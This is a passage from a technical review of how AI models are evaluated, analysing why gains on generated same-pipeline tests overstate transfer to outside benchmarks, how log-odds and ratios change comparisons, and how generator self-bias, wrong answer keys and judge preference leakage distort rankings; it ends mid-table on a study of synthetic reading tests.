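Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 points on the pipeline's own tasks, 4.6 on OpenThinker's and 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a gain of 1.2 points means the model solved about one more task after training, three instead of two. The scores after training are averages over five runs, which reduces the effect of chance, but a test on which a model solves only two or three tasks is still a poor measure of improvement.

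Qwen3-8B was first trained on 15,000 worked examples of shell commands and bug fixing, produced by a stronger model, GLM-4.6. After this training, but before reinforcement learning, it led Qwen2.5-7B by 32 points on the generated development set, but it solved one Terminal-Bench task and Qwen2.5-7B solved two. Terminal-Bench was too hard to separate these models, so it could not confirm or refute the lead.

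### Points, ratios and log-odds

Tan and colleagues offer a better comparison because their models start well above zero on most of the tests. They generated 4,000 training tasks from 2,000 public skills and had four stronger models solve them, producing 27,164 verified work sessions for supervised fine-tuning. SkillEval, their same-pipeline test, uses none of the skills in the training tasks. They also tested the models on three outside benchmarks. Each result is an average over four complete runs.

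The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B in DeepAgents, one of the two harnesses the team used. It lists the gain in points, the ratio of the score after training to the score before, and the gain in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks passed.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
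| SkillEval (same pipeline) | 51.62 | 70.53 | 18.91 | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| SkillsBench | 4.94 | 13.62 | 8.68 | 2.76 | 1.11 |
| MolBench-Bind | 31.76 | 47.30 | 15.54 | 1.49 | 0.66 |
| AgentSkillOS-Bench | 74.03 | 79.84 | 5.81 | 1.08 | 0.33 |

The gain on SkillEval is more than twice the gain on SkillsBench in points, but the SkillsBench gain is much larger as a ratio and also larger in log-odds. The SkillsBench score nearly tripled, which was impossible for SkillEval because its score started at 51.62. The team tested two models in two harnesses, and SkillsBench has the larger ratio in all four combinations and the larger log-odds gain in three. The exception is Gemma 4 E4B in the OpenCode harness, where the log-odds gain is 0.41 on SkillsBench and 0.54 on SkillEval.

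A simple model of testing explains why the measures disagree. Let a be a model's ability and d a task's difficulty, and suppose that the log-odds of success are a − d. If training raises ability by 1, the log-odds rise by 1 on every task, but the change in score depends on the starting score. The same model's score would rise from 50 to 73 percent on one test, from 5 to 12.5 percent on a harder one, and from 1 to 2.7 percent on a still harder one.

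If an outside benchmark is much harder, its gain in points should be smaller even when the model has learned something entirely general. A smaller gain outside the pipeline therefore does not by itself prove that training inflated the same-pipeline score. The SkillsBench score reached 13.6, higher than the 10.4 it would have reached if its log-odds had risen by exactly as much as on SkillEval.

The log-odds comparison above is exact only if all tasks in a test are equally difficult, and real tests mix easy and hard ones. A model that passes half the tasks 99 percent of the time and the other half 1 percent of the time scores 50 percent. Raising its log-odds of passing each task by 1 lifts that score only to about 51 percent. A small log-odds gain on an outside benchmark may therefore mean only that few of its tasks were close to the model's level of ability. SkillsBench and SkillEval also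 give partial credit, so their scores are not strictly shares of tasks passed.

The result also depends on which outside benchmark is used. The gain on SkillEval is larger than the gain on AgentSkillOS-Bench by all three measures, and larger than the gain on MolBench-Bind by every measure except the ratio. AgentSkillOS-Bench has only 30 tasks, which involve producing documents, videos and web pages, and MolBench-Bind has only 37, which involve comparing how strongly two molecules bind to a protein. Judging by SkillsBench alone, the training transferred in full, but AgentSkillOS-Bench suggests that much of the gain did not transfer.

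Points are still the right measure for a customer, because one who expects a 19-point improvement on work resembling SkillsBench will get less than half of that. Log-odds are useful for finding out whether the model learned something that works only on the pipeline's own tasks.

### The same measures applied to Endless Terminals

| Model and test | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
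| Qwen2.5-7B, own development set | 42.6 | 4.98 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenThinker | 4.6 | 2.18 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, own development set | 16.4 | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThinker | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6 | 6.09 | 1.87 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained less on Terminal-Bench than on the development set, whichever measure is used. If its log-odds had risen equally on both, it would have solved about 16 Terminal-Bench tasks (17.6 percent) instead of three. An error of one or two tasks could not explain that difference.

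Qwen3-8B does not fit the pattern. It gained fewer points on Terminal-Bench than on the development set, but its Terminal-Bench gain was larger in both ratio and log-odds. Those figures depend on the one Terminal-Bench task it solved before training, though the log-odds comparison would reverse only if it had solved at least four. On OpenThinker's tasks, it hardly improved by any measure.

For Llama-3.2-3B, the ratio and the log-odds gain are both undefined on the outside tests, because the model starts at zero on both tests. Adding half a success and half a failure to each count, a common remedy, gives a log-odds gain of 1.63 on Terminal-Bench, about the same as the development-set gain of 1.68. But adding a tenth instead of a half gives 3.07, so the choice of correction determines the result, rather than the data.

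In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) later trained a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately on 13 datasets using one recipe. Training on Endless Terminals raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5 to 28.4. This gain of 7.9 points is much larger than the 1.2 points Qwen2.5-7B gained on version 2.0, but in log-odds the two gains are nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.45. The close match is partly luck, because the runs differ in model, recipe, harness and benchmark version. Still, a gain of one task out of 89 can reflect about as much improvement as a gain of eight points.

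### New problems from the same program

Some benchmark builders treat fresh test problems as sufficient protection against inflated scores. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary programs rather than a language model to generate 44 kinds of reasoning problems, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudoku. A random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, determines which problems it generates. Each kind has more than 10^15 possible problems, so two seeds will almost never produce the same one.

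To find out what happens when developers train for the benchmark, Srivastava and colleagues generated 66,000 problems with seed 123, trained five models on them, and tested the models on problems from seed 42. These are the results of supervised fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Difficulty | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.6 | 89.2 | 27.6 | 1.64 |
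| Medium | 30.3 | 68.4 | 38.1 | 1.60 |
| Hard | 16.4 | 28.6 | 12.2 | 0.71 |

The reported overall score rose from 36.1 to 57.4, but the three scores after training average 62.1, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Reinforcement learning brought the overall score to 56.2.

Srivastava and colleagues present this as evidence that their benchmark resists gaming, because a model can improve only by learning methods that work on new problems. They contrast it with training directly on GSM8K's test questions, which raised the same model's score from 83.2 to 99.1 percent. The new seed rules out memorized answers but not learned templates, because the same programs generate the problems for both seeds. The training set has 22,000 medium problems in 49 variations, or about 450 per variation if they are evenly spread. A model that learned those 49 patterns would gain a great deal on seed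 42 and perhaps nothing on a sequence puzzle from another source. Srivastava and colleagues report no outside benchmark results for the trained models, so the experiment supports the claim that the models learned the training distribution but does not show whether their gains transfer.

The hard problems come in 68 variations, so training covered them about as thoroughly, yet their log-odds gain was less than half as large. Knowing the template evidently helps most when a short rule solves every problem of that kind, and much less when each problem needs its own long search, as a large Sudoku does.

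The gains also depended on the training mix. When the team raised the share of hard problems from 33 to 56 percent, the gain on hard problems grew from 12.2 to 14.8 points, while the gain fell from 27.6 to 18.2 points on easy problems and from 38.1 to 29.1 on medium ones. A general improvement in reasoning should have depended less on the mix.

### When the outside score falls

The choice between points, ratios and log-odds can change which of two gains is larger, but not whether a score rose or fell. If training raises the score on generated tasks and lowers it on real ones, the two results therefore conflict under any of these measures.

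*When Synthetic Data Hurts* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. Its models read a task description and search a library of 34,396 skills for the ones a separate agent will need to carry out the task. The measure is recall at 10, the share of a task's correct skills that appear among the top ten results. For real tasks, the team ran agents with various skills and counted a skill as correct if the agent using it passed more than half of the task's checks on average.

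The team fine-tuned a small Qwen search model on 13,271 examples: 157 real tasks, 4,256 rewordings of real tasks, and 8,858 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 invented to fit chosen skills. They compared an aggressive training recipe with a gentle one that changed fewer of the model's weights and used a quarter of the learning rate.

| Recall at 10 | Generated tasks (2,414) | SkillsBench (21) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (10) |
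|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
| Aggressive training | 0.577 | 0.507 | 0.650 |
| Gentle training | 0.608 | 0.540 | 0.850 |

A developer who looked only at the generated test would have approved the aggressively trained model, although it had become worse at finding skills for real tasks. But the real test sets are tiny, and the paper's figures for Terminal-Bench conflict. Its task-by-task list shows three of ten tasks getting worse, with an average fall of 0.20, while its significance test counts six tasks and an average fall of 0.40. Six public search benchmarks on other subjects provide better evidence. Aggressive training lowered recall on all six, for instance from 0.476 to 0.365 on finance questions.

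Generated data need not do this damage. The gentle recipe produced the larger gain on generated tasks and almost no loss elsewhere, so the damage came from forgetting, which happens when training overwrites abilities the model already had. Murtaza and colleagues also tried several penalties for drifting from the original model, but the size of the update mattered much more. With small updates, recall was about the same without a penalty.

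A same-pipeline test is poorly suited to detecting forgetting because it covers only the work the model has just practiced. Even a small outside benchmark can give some warning of it.

### Training on the test task

The problem is older than generated agent tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. Examples include adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text and choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. Unlike training on the test data, this does not require any test questions. They consider the practice nearly unavoidable and do not regard it as misconduct, but they argue that it distorts comparisons between models trained on the test task to different degrees.

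They took 56 base models, meaning models without later instruction training, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this formula:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models rise above guessing once log C exceeds c, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

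Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage of newer models shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training. Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher, so fine-tuning had not just raised every model to the same score.

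The team could not tell directly from this comparison what the newer models had trained on, so they recreated the effect by fine-tuning a group of older models on the task data. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without the fine-tuning. When the team trained both groups further on the task data, the advantage fell to 0.6 points.

They also propose this as an adjustment, giving each model the same, sufficient training on the test task before comparing them. For a same-pipeline test, that would mean training the rival on the generator's training tasks as well. The comparison would then show which model performs better after equal preparation. This requires access to the rival's weights or a fine-tuning service, which many closed models do not offer. Because the adjustment doesn't change the test tasks, two models trained equally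 on generated invoices can be compared fairly on generated invoices, but their scores may still greatly overstate how well they handle real ones.

### Which causes the data can separate

A model may gain more on same-pipeline tests than on outside benchmarks for at least four reasons. It may have learned the test's format and tools. It may have learned the generator's templates. The generated tasks may be easier, so the same improvement adds more points. Or the model may have learned a real skill that is only part of the skills that the outside benchmark tests.

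The evidence on format and tools is the clearest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by how probable a model finds each possible answer. In that form, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with listed options, the newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. Only the format had changed, so the newer models must have been better at it.

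Tan and colleagues changed the harness instead. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on work sessions recorded in one harness and tested it in the other. The model kept 50 to 58 percent of the gain from training in the matching harness on SkillsBench, and 49 to 52 percent on SkillEval. About half of what it learned was therefore tied to the harness both inside and outside the pipeline, so harness habits explain very little of the difference between the two gains.

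The MolBench-Bind results also suggest that learning to work in the setting can be mistaken for learning the subject. Each question asks the agent to choose between two molecules, so guessing should give about 50 percent. Qwen3.5-9B scored 31.8 before training and 47.3 after. The most likely explanation is that many runs ended without a usable answer and that training made this rarer. The 15.5-point gain is useful to anyone running the agent, but it is not evidence that the model learned chemistry.

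By contrast, answer format can explain only part of the gain on BeyondBench. Before training, 93.4 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's responses already followed the required format, so correcting the rest could have added at most 6.6 points to the overall score, which rose by 21.3 points.

Generated tasks are often easier than outside ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference in gains this explains. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 92 percent of a sample of Endless Terminals tasks at the first attempt, according to Ivison and colleagues. Converting scores to log-odds adjusts for a difference in average difficulty. In Tan and colleagues' results, that adjustment is enough to account for the larger gain on SkillEval than on SkillsBench, but it does not fully account for Qwen2.5-7B's larger gain on Endless Terminals than on Terminal-Bench. Part of the remaining gap could still come from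 the way difficulty is spread, if most Terminal-Bench tasks were so hard that no plausible improvement would have let the model solve them. Comparing generated and outside tasks that the untrained model solves equally often would test this, but none of these studies did so.

Learned templates and narrow skill are the hardest pair to separate, because both produce large gains on the generator's tasks and small ones elsewhere. Either could explain what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Tan and colleagues' separate skill pool removes the most obvious shared templates from SkillEval, although two different skills for editing spreadsheets may still lead the generator to write similar tasks. When Tan and colleagues tested the models without the skill files, training added only 0.5 to 5.7 points on SkillEval and SkillsBench, compared with 8.7 to 18.9 with the files. If the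 models had mainly memorized the generator's templates, they should have kept more of their gain on SkillEval without the files, so the result points to a real skill in using them.

The evidence from Endless Terminals is weaker. Gandhi and colleagues examined the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that their best model, a trained Qwen3-8B, failed in all five runs. In 39, the model repeated the same commands in a loop or ran out of turns. It had trained with a limit of 16 turns but was tested with a limit of 64, so it had never practiced long tasks. In the other 38, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in specialized fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics. The model solved six of 26 software engineering tasks at least once, but none of the 11 tasks in mathematics, machine learning and model training. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their pipeline may not cover these subjects well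 enough.

That is consistent with a real but narrow skill. But the breakdown covers only the trained model, so it does not show where the model improved. The development-set score also does not separate tasks with familiar templates from tasks with new ones. The published scores therefore do not show whether Qwen2.5-7B's 42.6-point gain came mostly from general competence with files and logs or mostly from recurring templates.

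SWE-Smith, one of Ivison and colleagues' 13 datasets, is a collection of bug-fixing tasks from software projects. Training on it raised Qwen3.5-9B's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score to 27.3, compared with 28.4 for Endless Terminals, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. Bug-fixing tasks share few templates with generated log and file tasks, so most of the gain on this outside benchmark probably came from something the model learned from both datasets, such as how to work through a long job in a terminal without giving up or repeating the same steps. The model doesn't learn this from every dataset, since training on another one, TerminalTraj, lowered the score to 15.9.

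## How a generated test favours the model that wrote it

When a model writes a test and then takes it, it tends to do better than it does on human-written tests. It may choose subjects it is good at, word the questions in a way that suits it, or put its own mistakes into the answer key. Researchers call this advantage self-bias, and it distorts any comparison between that model and others. A model trained on the test writer's tasks or solutions may share the advantage, because it can learn the same patterns, but there is much less evidence for this.

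### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own test does not show that a model is benefiting from self-bias, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models. Let R(M | T) be model M's accuracy on test T divided by the reference models' average accuracy on T. The bias towards M of a test written by generator G is

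B(M | G) = R(M | test written by G) − R(M | human-written test)

Self-bias, B(M | M), is the bias when the model wrote the test itself. Suppose a model scores 84 percent on its own test, where the reference models average 70, and 66 percent on a human-written test, where they average 60. Its relative performance is 1.20 on its own test and 1.10 on the human-written one, so its self-bias is 0.10.

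Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generated tests with the pipeline from the team's earlier *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, and every model then took every test. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, where the human-written test was MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, where it was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If the reference models average 60 percent, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about 6 points to a model's score.

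The human-written tests are a flawed baseline because some of the seven models had probably trained on them. A statistical check flagged two models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Training on the benchmark makes a model's self-bias look too small, and it makes the other models' self-bias look too large by raising the average they are compared with. These errors cancel in the average over all seven models, because the same seven served as the reference group and their relative performances on any test therefore average exactly 1. The averages of 0.103 and 0.058 are therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any single model.

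### Wrong keys, subject matter and wording

Yuan and colleagues attribute self-bias to three causes. To isolate each one, they changed part of a test and measured how much the model's relative performance rose above its level on the human-written test.

| Cause | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Written by people | Written by the tested model | 0.092 | 0.055 |
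| Choice of subject matter | Written by the tested model, reworded by o3-mini | Written by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Written by people, reworded by the tested model | Written by people | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67 percent of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. That sum is larger than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 compared with 0.058 in language understanding), so these percentages are not shares of the self-bias. One possible reason for the difference is that models make more mistakes when they produce answer keys for questions they did not write than for their own.

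The subject-matter effect is defined using human annotators, but the experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini instead because human annotation would have taken too long. Two of the seven generators are also OpenAI models. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as they do, the measured subject-matter effect includes part of the wrong-key effect.

An error in the answer key helps the generator if the generator repeats that error when it takes the test. Suppose a question asks for the total of a 1,000-dollar invoice after a 10 percent discount and then a 10 percent tax, and the generator's key gives 1,000 dollars. The correct total is 990 dollars, because the tax applies to only 900 dollars. If the generator answers 1,000 again, it earns a point, while a rival that answers 990 gets nothing.

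Enough of these errors can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the answer key is wrong on 12, about the rate o3-mini found in the generated mathematics tests. The generator and a rival each answer 77 of the other 88 questions correctly. On the 12 with wrong keys, the generator repeats its own mistake nine times and answers correctly once, while the rival makes the generator's mistake twice and answers correctly eight times. The generator therefore scores 86 and the rival 79, although a correct key would give them 78 and 85.

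| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the generator's key | 86 | 79 |
| Score with a correct key | 78 | 85 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average, models score at least as well with their own keys as with each other's. For a given question, let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y, both when it writes the key and when it takes the test. Model i then agrees with its own key with probability Σ p_i(y)², and with model j's key with probability Σ p_i(y) p_j(y). Averaged over T models, the advantage of using one's own key, rather than a key from a randomly chosen member of the group, is

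(1/2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²

This average gain is never negative, and it is zero only when every model is as likely as the others to give each answer. A single model may still gain nothing. For example, with two possible answers, a model that picks each half the time matches any answer key half the time, whichever model wrote it.

The proof assumes that the generator writes the answer key the same way it would answer the question. That is true of AgentAtlas but not of Fisher-R1, where a program computes the key. Yuan and colleagues tested only question-answering, so wrong keys may contribute much less to self-bias on agent tasks with computed keys.

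### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Translations and open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so a model often grades the responses, and it may favour itself when grading too. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of writing and grading separately, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. For each of six translation directions, each model wrote 200 texts, all three models translated them, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The team then ranked the translations of each text by grade, with 1 as the best.

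These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Ties are common and evidently share the better rank, so most of the averages are well below 2.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model ranks higher on its own test. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55.

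One experiment isolated the effect of writing the test by using MetricX-QE, an independent program that scores translations, as the grader. Another isolated the effect of grading by using human-written texts.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

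Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing a test and from grading it compound. All three models showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test. Claude also showed more than when it only graded, but Gemini and GPT showed less. The grading experiment used different texts, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. There is clearer evidence that grading produces more bias than writing does.

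The measure also exaggerates how much each model favours itself. If every test favours its writer, a model ranks too high on its own test and too low on its rivals' tests, and the difference between the two ranks includes both errors. The study has no human rankings of these translations to show which model was best.

Part of the writing effect seems to come from repetitive texts. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts and 5.8 percent of GPT's repeated the same phrases over and over, but none of Claude's did. The effect shrank from −0.24 on Gemini's 50 most repetitive texts to −0.17 on its 50 most varied. For GPT it shrank from −0.30 to −0.20, and for Claude it went from −0.21 to slightly above zero.

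Models also wrote easier-to-translate texts when they had to supply a reference translation at the same time. A generator that writes each task together with its answer key may likewise avoid tasks it cannot do.

Self-bias was weaker in languages the models handle well. Gemini showed none when translating from Kurdish, and no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction when it wrote the source texts in English. With open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost none, but GPT's was about −0.21 in both languages, close to its −0.22 in Bemba. Most generated agent tasks are in English, so the results for low-resource languages probably overstate self-bias on those tasks.

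Frontier models could still test much weaker ones. On Bemba, all three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. The average ranks they gave were mostly close, though GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3 about a quarter of a rank lower than the other two did. Self-bias is therefore a much smaller concern when the generator is not one of the models being compared and the gaps between those models are large.

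### Evidence that the effect is small or confined to the generator

An early study, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), found much less self-bias. Six models generated data based on six language datasets, for tasks such as recognizing what a user wants or finding names in a text. The researchers calculated how far each model scored above or below the average of all six on each generated dataset. A model's "bias factor" is this margin on its own data minus its average margin on the other models' data. The researchers concluded that larger models show little or no bias and smaller ones slightly favour their own data.

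The low averages are informative, but the link with model size is weak. GPT-4o had a higher average bias factor than GPT-4o-mini, 0.033 compared with 0.019. The paper lists an average of −0.095 for the larger Llama model, but this is the sum of its six results. Their mean is about −0.02, which is also higher than the smaller Llama's average of about −0.04. Only in the Mixtral family did the larger model have a lower average, and much of the smaller model's average of 0.061 comes from a result of 0.223 on tweets. Bias also varied by task, with GPT-4o's bias factor reaching 0.113 on questions about flights.

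*DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, examined whether models score higher on tasks written by a model from the same company. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about a third of its 1,800 tasks, and nine newer models then attempted them. After a regression adjusted for differences between models, generators, programming languages and task types, the advantage for models from the generator's family was small and not statistically significant. The three generators' tasks also ranked the nine models similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.91 between any two rankings. Human reviewers had checked the tasks and hidden code graded the completions, which should have removed many wrong answer keys. The three generators did not take the test, so the result applies only to other models from their families.

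*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can find the sentence that does not belong in a text. None of the four model families came first on its own test. This is weaker evidence against such an advantage, because a model that rises from fourth to second on its own test still benefits.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment, which changed the model that generated the test. Its pipeline writes two conversations about the same document and plants a flaw in one. The tested model must identify the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the published test and ranked second of 21 models on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

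The order of the other 19 models hardly changed, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.979. For 19 models without ties, this means none moved more than four places. The 19 include close relatives of both generators, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a large advantage for a generator's whole family is unlikely. A small advantage could have gone unnoticed, because the second version of the test had only 107 usable pairs.

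These results are reasonably consistent. A model's advantage on a test it generated can raise its rank by several places, while other models from the same family gain little, at least when the test has a fixed answer key or grading code.

### When the generator taught the tested model

A model may have trained on the generator's output whether or not the two are related. The training may use the generator's tasks, with rewards based on its answer keys, or its worked solutions, which makes the model the generator's student. Either kind of training could pass on habits that the generator does not share with other models in its family.

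The best evidence on student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, concerns grading. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students' answers to new questions in head-to-head comparisons.

The preference leakage score measures how much better a pair of students do when each is judged by its own teacher. Suppose a student wins 60 percent of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40 percent when the other student's teacher is. Its win rate with its own teacher is 20 percent higher than its average of 50 percent. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher.

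| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote the training answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series of models | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was absent between the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, where the score was −0.1 percent. Much of the effect came from style. Judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82 percent accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for a GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

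Style should therefore matter much less when code or a fixed key does the grading. When a language model grades open-ended work, the developer should not use the student's teacher or a closely related model as the judge. Judges can favour related models even when no teacher is known. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

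*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing related systems on a generated test. The team analyzed search systems from a 2023 competition for which both people and GPT-4 had written queries and judged which documents were relevant. Under GPT-4's judgements, systems built on GPT gained an additional 0.032 in mean average precision, a measure of search quality. The additional 0.018 they gained on another measure, NDCG, was not statistically significant. The team concludes that the bias matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons between systems.

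But the regression estimates this advantage only for GPT-4's judgements, not for its queries. The evidence that GPT-4's queries favour these systems comes from plots of just 18 queries. A search system that calls GPT also differs from a model that learned from it.

We have to infer how a generator's wrong keys affect a model trained on its tasks. If the generator's mistakes in the 100-question example follow rules, such as always treating a 10 percent discount and a 10 percent tax as cancelling out, the rival can learn those rules by training on thousands of the generator's tasks with rewards from its keys. If the rival then makes the generator's mistake on 10 of the 12 questions with wrong keys and answers only one correctly, its score on the generated test rises from 79 to 87, while its score with a correct key falls from 85 to 78. Random errors in the key would not have this effect, because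 the model would have no rule to learn.

The choice of subjects should also favour the trained model, because it was trained on the ones the generator picks most often. Wording probably matters less, since it contributed only about 0.02 to the generators' self-bias.

An experiment could check the inference about keys by measuring B(M | G) before and after training on G's tasks, once with G's original keys and once with corrected ones. None of these studies included this experiment. Using different models to write the training and test tasks, as SkillRet does, is a sensible precaution, but it is less effective the more the two models make the same mistakes.

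### Pooling tests from several generators

Yuan and colleagues designed a remedy for each cause of self-bias and then combined the tests from several generators.

To broaden the subject matter, each generator lists attributes of possible questions, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, and works from a merged version of all the lists. To vary the wording, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question. To correct the answer key, all the generators answer each question, and the generator that wrote the question reads their answers and reasoning before deciding on the final one.

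The combined test draws more questions from generators whose results agree with those of the group. Let x_i be the list of the models' relative performances on generator i's test, and let α_i be that test's share of the combined test. The shares start out equal. The algorithm computes the group result x̄ = Σ α_i x_i, then sets each new share in proportion to

max(0, correlation of x_i with x̄) + 0.000001

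and repeats both steps until the shares stop changing.

The table shows how these steps affected the mathematics tests. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on the human-written one.

| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Merged attributes only | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.795 |
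| Key correction only | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, combined in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, combined in weighted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two generation pipelines, the full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30 percent more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. Correcting the answer keys reduced self-bias in mathematics by only 8 percent, although wrong keys were supposedly the main cause of that bias. The correction raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, as judged by o3-mini.

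The fall in self-bias is also partly arithmetic. If a model wrote only a fifth of a combined test, its advantage on that fifth affects its overall score much less. If the generators are also the reference models, their average bias on a combined test must be zero, however bad the test is, because their relative performances always average 1. The experiments drew reference models from a larger group of 16, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. The higher correlation with human-written tests is therefore better evidence that the method works than the fall in self-bias is.

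Combining generators cannot remove a mistake they all make. Suppose three generators each get 12 percent of answers wrong, and the majority answer becomes the key. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on about 4 percent of questions, and even then they may not give the same wrong answer. If all three make the same mistakes, the key is still wrong on 12 percent. The weighting could make this worse, because a generator that avoids the shared mistakes may agree less with the group and so receive a smaller share of the test.

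Pooling tasks from several generators does not reduce the effects of training if the developer also uses those generators to produce the training tasks, because the tested model has then practiced on tasks from every generator in the pool.

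## Difficulty, variety and model rankings compared with human-written tests

A generated test may be a poor substitute for a human-written one even if its answer keys are correct and it has no connection to the models it tests, because its tasks may be easier or more alike. Easier tasks raise scores, which undermines any claim about how well a model will do in use. They don't necessarily change how the models rank, and studies disagree sharply on whether they do.

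### Two reading tests written twice

The most careful comparison is in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), which used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two human-written tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement, and DROP asks questions that need counting, comparison or arithmetic. Both tests also include edited versions of their questions. CondaQA's edits reword the negation, change what it applies to, or remove it. The DROP edits compared in the paper add a reasoning step. A model that has the skill should answer both the original and edited versions correctly.

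For each promising prompt, one researcher checked 16 outputs against the original guidelines. The instructions for human workers made poor prompts. It worked better to generate eight questions per passage, have the model check each one, and keep the first that passed.

| Share of valid questions (%) | CondaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written for human workers | 25.0 | 62.5 |
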